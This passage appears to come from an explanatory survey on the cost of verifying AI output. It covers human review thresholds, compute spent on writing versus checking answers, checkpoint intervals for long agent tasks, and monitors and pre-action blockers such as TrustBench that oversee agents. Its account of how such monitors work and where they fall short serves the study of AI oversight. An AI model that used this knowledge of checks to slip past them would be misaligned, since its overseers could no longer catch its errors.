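This calculation assumes that the person catches 80% of errors among the flagged answers, the same rate as among all answers. The rate could be higher, because more than half of the flagged answers are wrong and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. The rate also depends on whether the person and the model notice the same errors. If the person would catch all 60 flagged errors but only 20 of the other 40, full review is worth its cost only when the loss per error is above about $666. If the person would catch 40 of the flagged errors and all of the others, that threshold falls to $333.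 The formula leaves out delays, the cost of replacing rejected answers, and right answers that the person rejects.

The loss from a wrong answer usually varies. Bhati recommends adapting review to risk, with little checking for a documentation change and several independent checks for a high-risk software change. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers would cost $2,100 each if wrong and the other 950 would cost $100 each, so the average is still $200. Sending all 50 to the person, whether or not the model flags them, adds about $670 in review costs and prevents about $3,360 in losses. The total cost falls from $12,075 to about $9,400.

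The cheapest scheme also depends on who bears the loss. Kleppmann notes that users, rather than developers, often bear the losses from software bugs. If the company in the example bore only $30 of each $200 loss, its cheapest choice would be not to check at all, and its customers would lose $17,000. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue for making companies liable for the harm their AI systems do, which would give them a reason to spend more on verification.

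### Writing more answers or checking them

A system with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between writing answers and checking them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. In the first, a model writes many solutions and the most common answer is chosen. In the second, the model writes fewer solutions, assesses each several times and returns the one with the best average score.

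With S solutions and V assessments of each, the computing cost is proportional to

S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of an assessment divided by the length of a solution. The trained verifiers in the study had λ = 2. Eight solutions with 32 assessments each therefore cost as much as 520 solutions with none.

Earlier comparisons left out the computing used for the assessments. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the verifier needed eight times as much computing as voting to match its results, though it had looked more efficient because it needed only a quarter as many solutions. It needed 128 times as much computing to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five of the test's 128 problems.

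Verification was more useful on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On a harder mathematics contest, the verifier almost doubled the success rate of voting but used 256 times as much computing. Singhi and colleagues looked for the best way to split each computing budget between writing solutions and assessing them. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of assessments per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should therefore write about 3.7 times as many solutions and assess each about 2.5 times as often.

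These ratios come from small or older models that checked solutions only by reading them. A model trained to verify needed up to 16 times less computing, so the ratios could change as verifiers improve. They also don't apply when a program can test an answer with a fraction of the computing needed to write it.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) proposes as a general rule that extra computing counts as useful only if a comparison at the same budget shows that it made the results more correct. Agent-as-a-Verifier has not yet passed such a test.

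### How often to check during a long task

An agent on a long task can make a mistake early and build on it for many steps. Checking every step takes many verifier calls, but checking only at the end may mean redoing everything. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a simple scheme in which the agent saves its state, takes k steps and calls a verifier. If the verifier rejects the work, the agent returns to the saved state and tries again. Engineers had already studied a mathematically identical problem for computers that make undetected errors.

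Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, a check costs as much as v steps, and the verifier never makes a mistake. The expected cost per completed step is

(k + v) / (k × (1 − ε)^k)

When errors are rare, this is lowest when k is roughly the square root of v/ε. If 1% of steps go wrong and a check takes as much work as four steps, the agent should check about every 20 steps. A 100-step task then takes about as much work as 147 steps on average, compared with 284 if the agent checks only at the end and 505 if it checks every step. If the error rate fell to a quarter of that, the best interval would only double.

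People also need time to find and explain an error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked the result, looked through the steps for the first mistake, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the work. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time this process takes, and tested it with 48 people supervising a simulated agent.

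Checking at the recommended points, rather than only at the end, cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. It cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. However, six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and people would gain less from stopping to check an agent that usually succeeds.

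Checking at equal intervals may also be wasteful, because some moments in a task are riskier than others. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small model operate a computer while two even smaller ones monitored its written reasoning and actions. One monitor looked for signs that the agent was stuck, such as repeated clicks, and handed control to a large model when it found them. The other looked for completed milestones, and at each one the large model checked whether the work still matched the user's request.

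| Method | Desktop tasks: success | Desktop tasks: cost each | Web tasks: success | Web tasks: cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 43.3% | $0.02 | 30.3% | under $0.01 |
| Large-model checks at fixed intervals | 55.1% | $0.07 | 52.5% | $0.24 |
| Large model called by the monitors | 58.2% | $0.05 | 58.8% | $0.21 |
| Large model throughout | 60.1% | $0.13 | 60.1% | $0.34 |

The monitors did better than checking at fixed intervals and cost less on both sets of tasks. Some of the improvement may come from handing stuck tasks to the large model, not from better timing of the checks. The cheapest method to run isn't necessarily the cheapest overall. On desktop tasks, using the large model throughout cost about 8 cents more per task and succeeded 1.9 percentage points more often. If that small difference is real, using the large model throughout saves money when a failed task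 costs more than about $4.

### Checking before an agent acts

Going back to a saved state doesn't help if the agent has already sent an email to the wrong person or deleted the only copy of a file, so the check has to come first. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, March 2026) describes TrustBench, which intercepts an action after an agent has chosen it and before it runs.

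TrustBench combines two kinds of evidence. The first is the agent's stated confidence, adjusted for how well that agent's confidence has matched an LLM judge's scores. If an agent often reports 90% confidence in poor work, TrustBench lowers its later confidence scores. The second is a set of quick checks that need no answer key, such as whether citations are valid and information is recent. The quick checks count for 70% of the combined score. TrustBench then allows the action, issues a warning or blocks it. Separate modules hold the rules for different fields, so the healthcare module can require evidence from trusted medical sources.

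TrustBench's median delay was under 200 milliseconds, while Agent-as-a-Verifier takes tens of minutes to check a finished task. In tests on medical, financial and general factual questions, TrustBench cut harmful actions to 10% to 13% of their original number. Adjusted confidence alone reduced them only slightly. Using a module outside its field raised the rate of harm by 25% to 35%.

These results are less informative about real agents than they look. The tests came from question-answering benchmarks, and the "harmful actions" included false statements. Sharma and colleagues also measured the reduction on actions already identified as harmful. They don't report how often TrustBench blocks safe actions, which matters because a system that blocked everything would also remove all the harm. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful, and TrustBench blocks 88% of the harmful actions and 5% of the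 safe ones. About 85% of the actions it blocks would be safe, and people might soon start to override it.

### Will verification become the main cost of using AI?

Catalini and colleagues think it will. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost of verification = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

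A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. Even if reviewing the investment takes an hour, the reviewer remains responsible for it during those years. Experts can anticipate outcomes sooner, but they charge more. An expert who is twice as experienced but charges three times as much costs 50% more per verification. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the practice through which people become experts. They expect companies to resort to checking samples, and in many cases to use AI without adequate checks.

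The software researcher Monperrus similarly argues that an AI can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each new reader of a paper has to check it again. If an author spends an extra hour making an argument easier to check and saves each of 50 readers ten minutes, the readers save more than eight hours in total.

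Some evidence from software fits this view. Bhati cites an estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI agents raised the number of code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the difference partly to review and testing, but notes that demand for software may also limit releases.

Others expect AI to make verification much less work as well. Kleppmann hopes that AI-written proofs will let people skip reviewing AI-written code. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an old rule of thumb that it takes 40 hours to turn a page of an undergraduate textbook into a formal proof. If research is 20 times harder, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, while the AI took 17 hours.

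This comparison exaggerates the saving, because many agents worked in parallel during those 17 hours. A commenter on Cook's post estimated the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, which would pay for roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that rough estimate, formalising the proof became about 13 times cheaper, whereas comparing hours alone gives a factor of nearly 8,000. Small proofs can still be cheap enough for everyday use, and Cook has used AI to write them for blog posts.

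Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI where checking is easy, as with mathematical proofs, and Kleppmann accepts that people will still have to make sure the specification is right. They differ mainly over how many tasks will become easy to check. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) takes a middle position. AI agents make work cheaper to produce but not equally cheap to defend, though better tools should narrow that gap where checking is hard only because nobody has built them.

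In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI can do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing grows. They argue that the savings would be misleading because the checker and the system it checks may share the same errors. Shared errors are a serious problem for panels of similar models, but much less of one for a proof assistant or a test run on the actual system. The dispute is therefore largely about how reliable automated checks will become. In the example of 1,000 answers, reliability matters far more than price. Making the model check free would reduce the total cost from $12,075 to $11,975. Raising the share of wrong answers it flags from 60% to 90%, without adding false alarms, would reduce the total to $7,725, most of it losses from missed errors.
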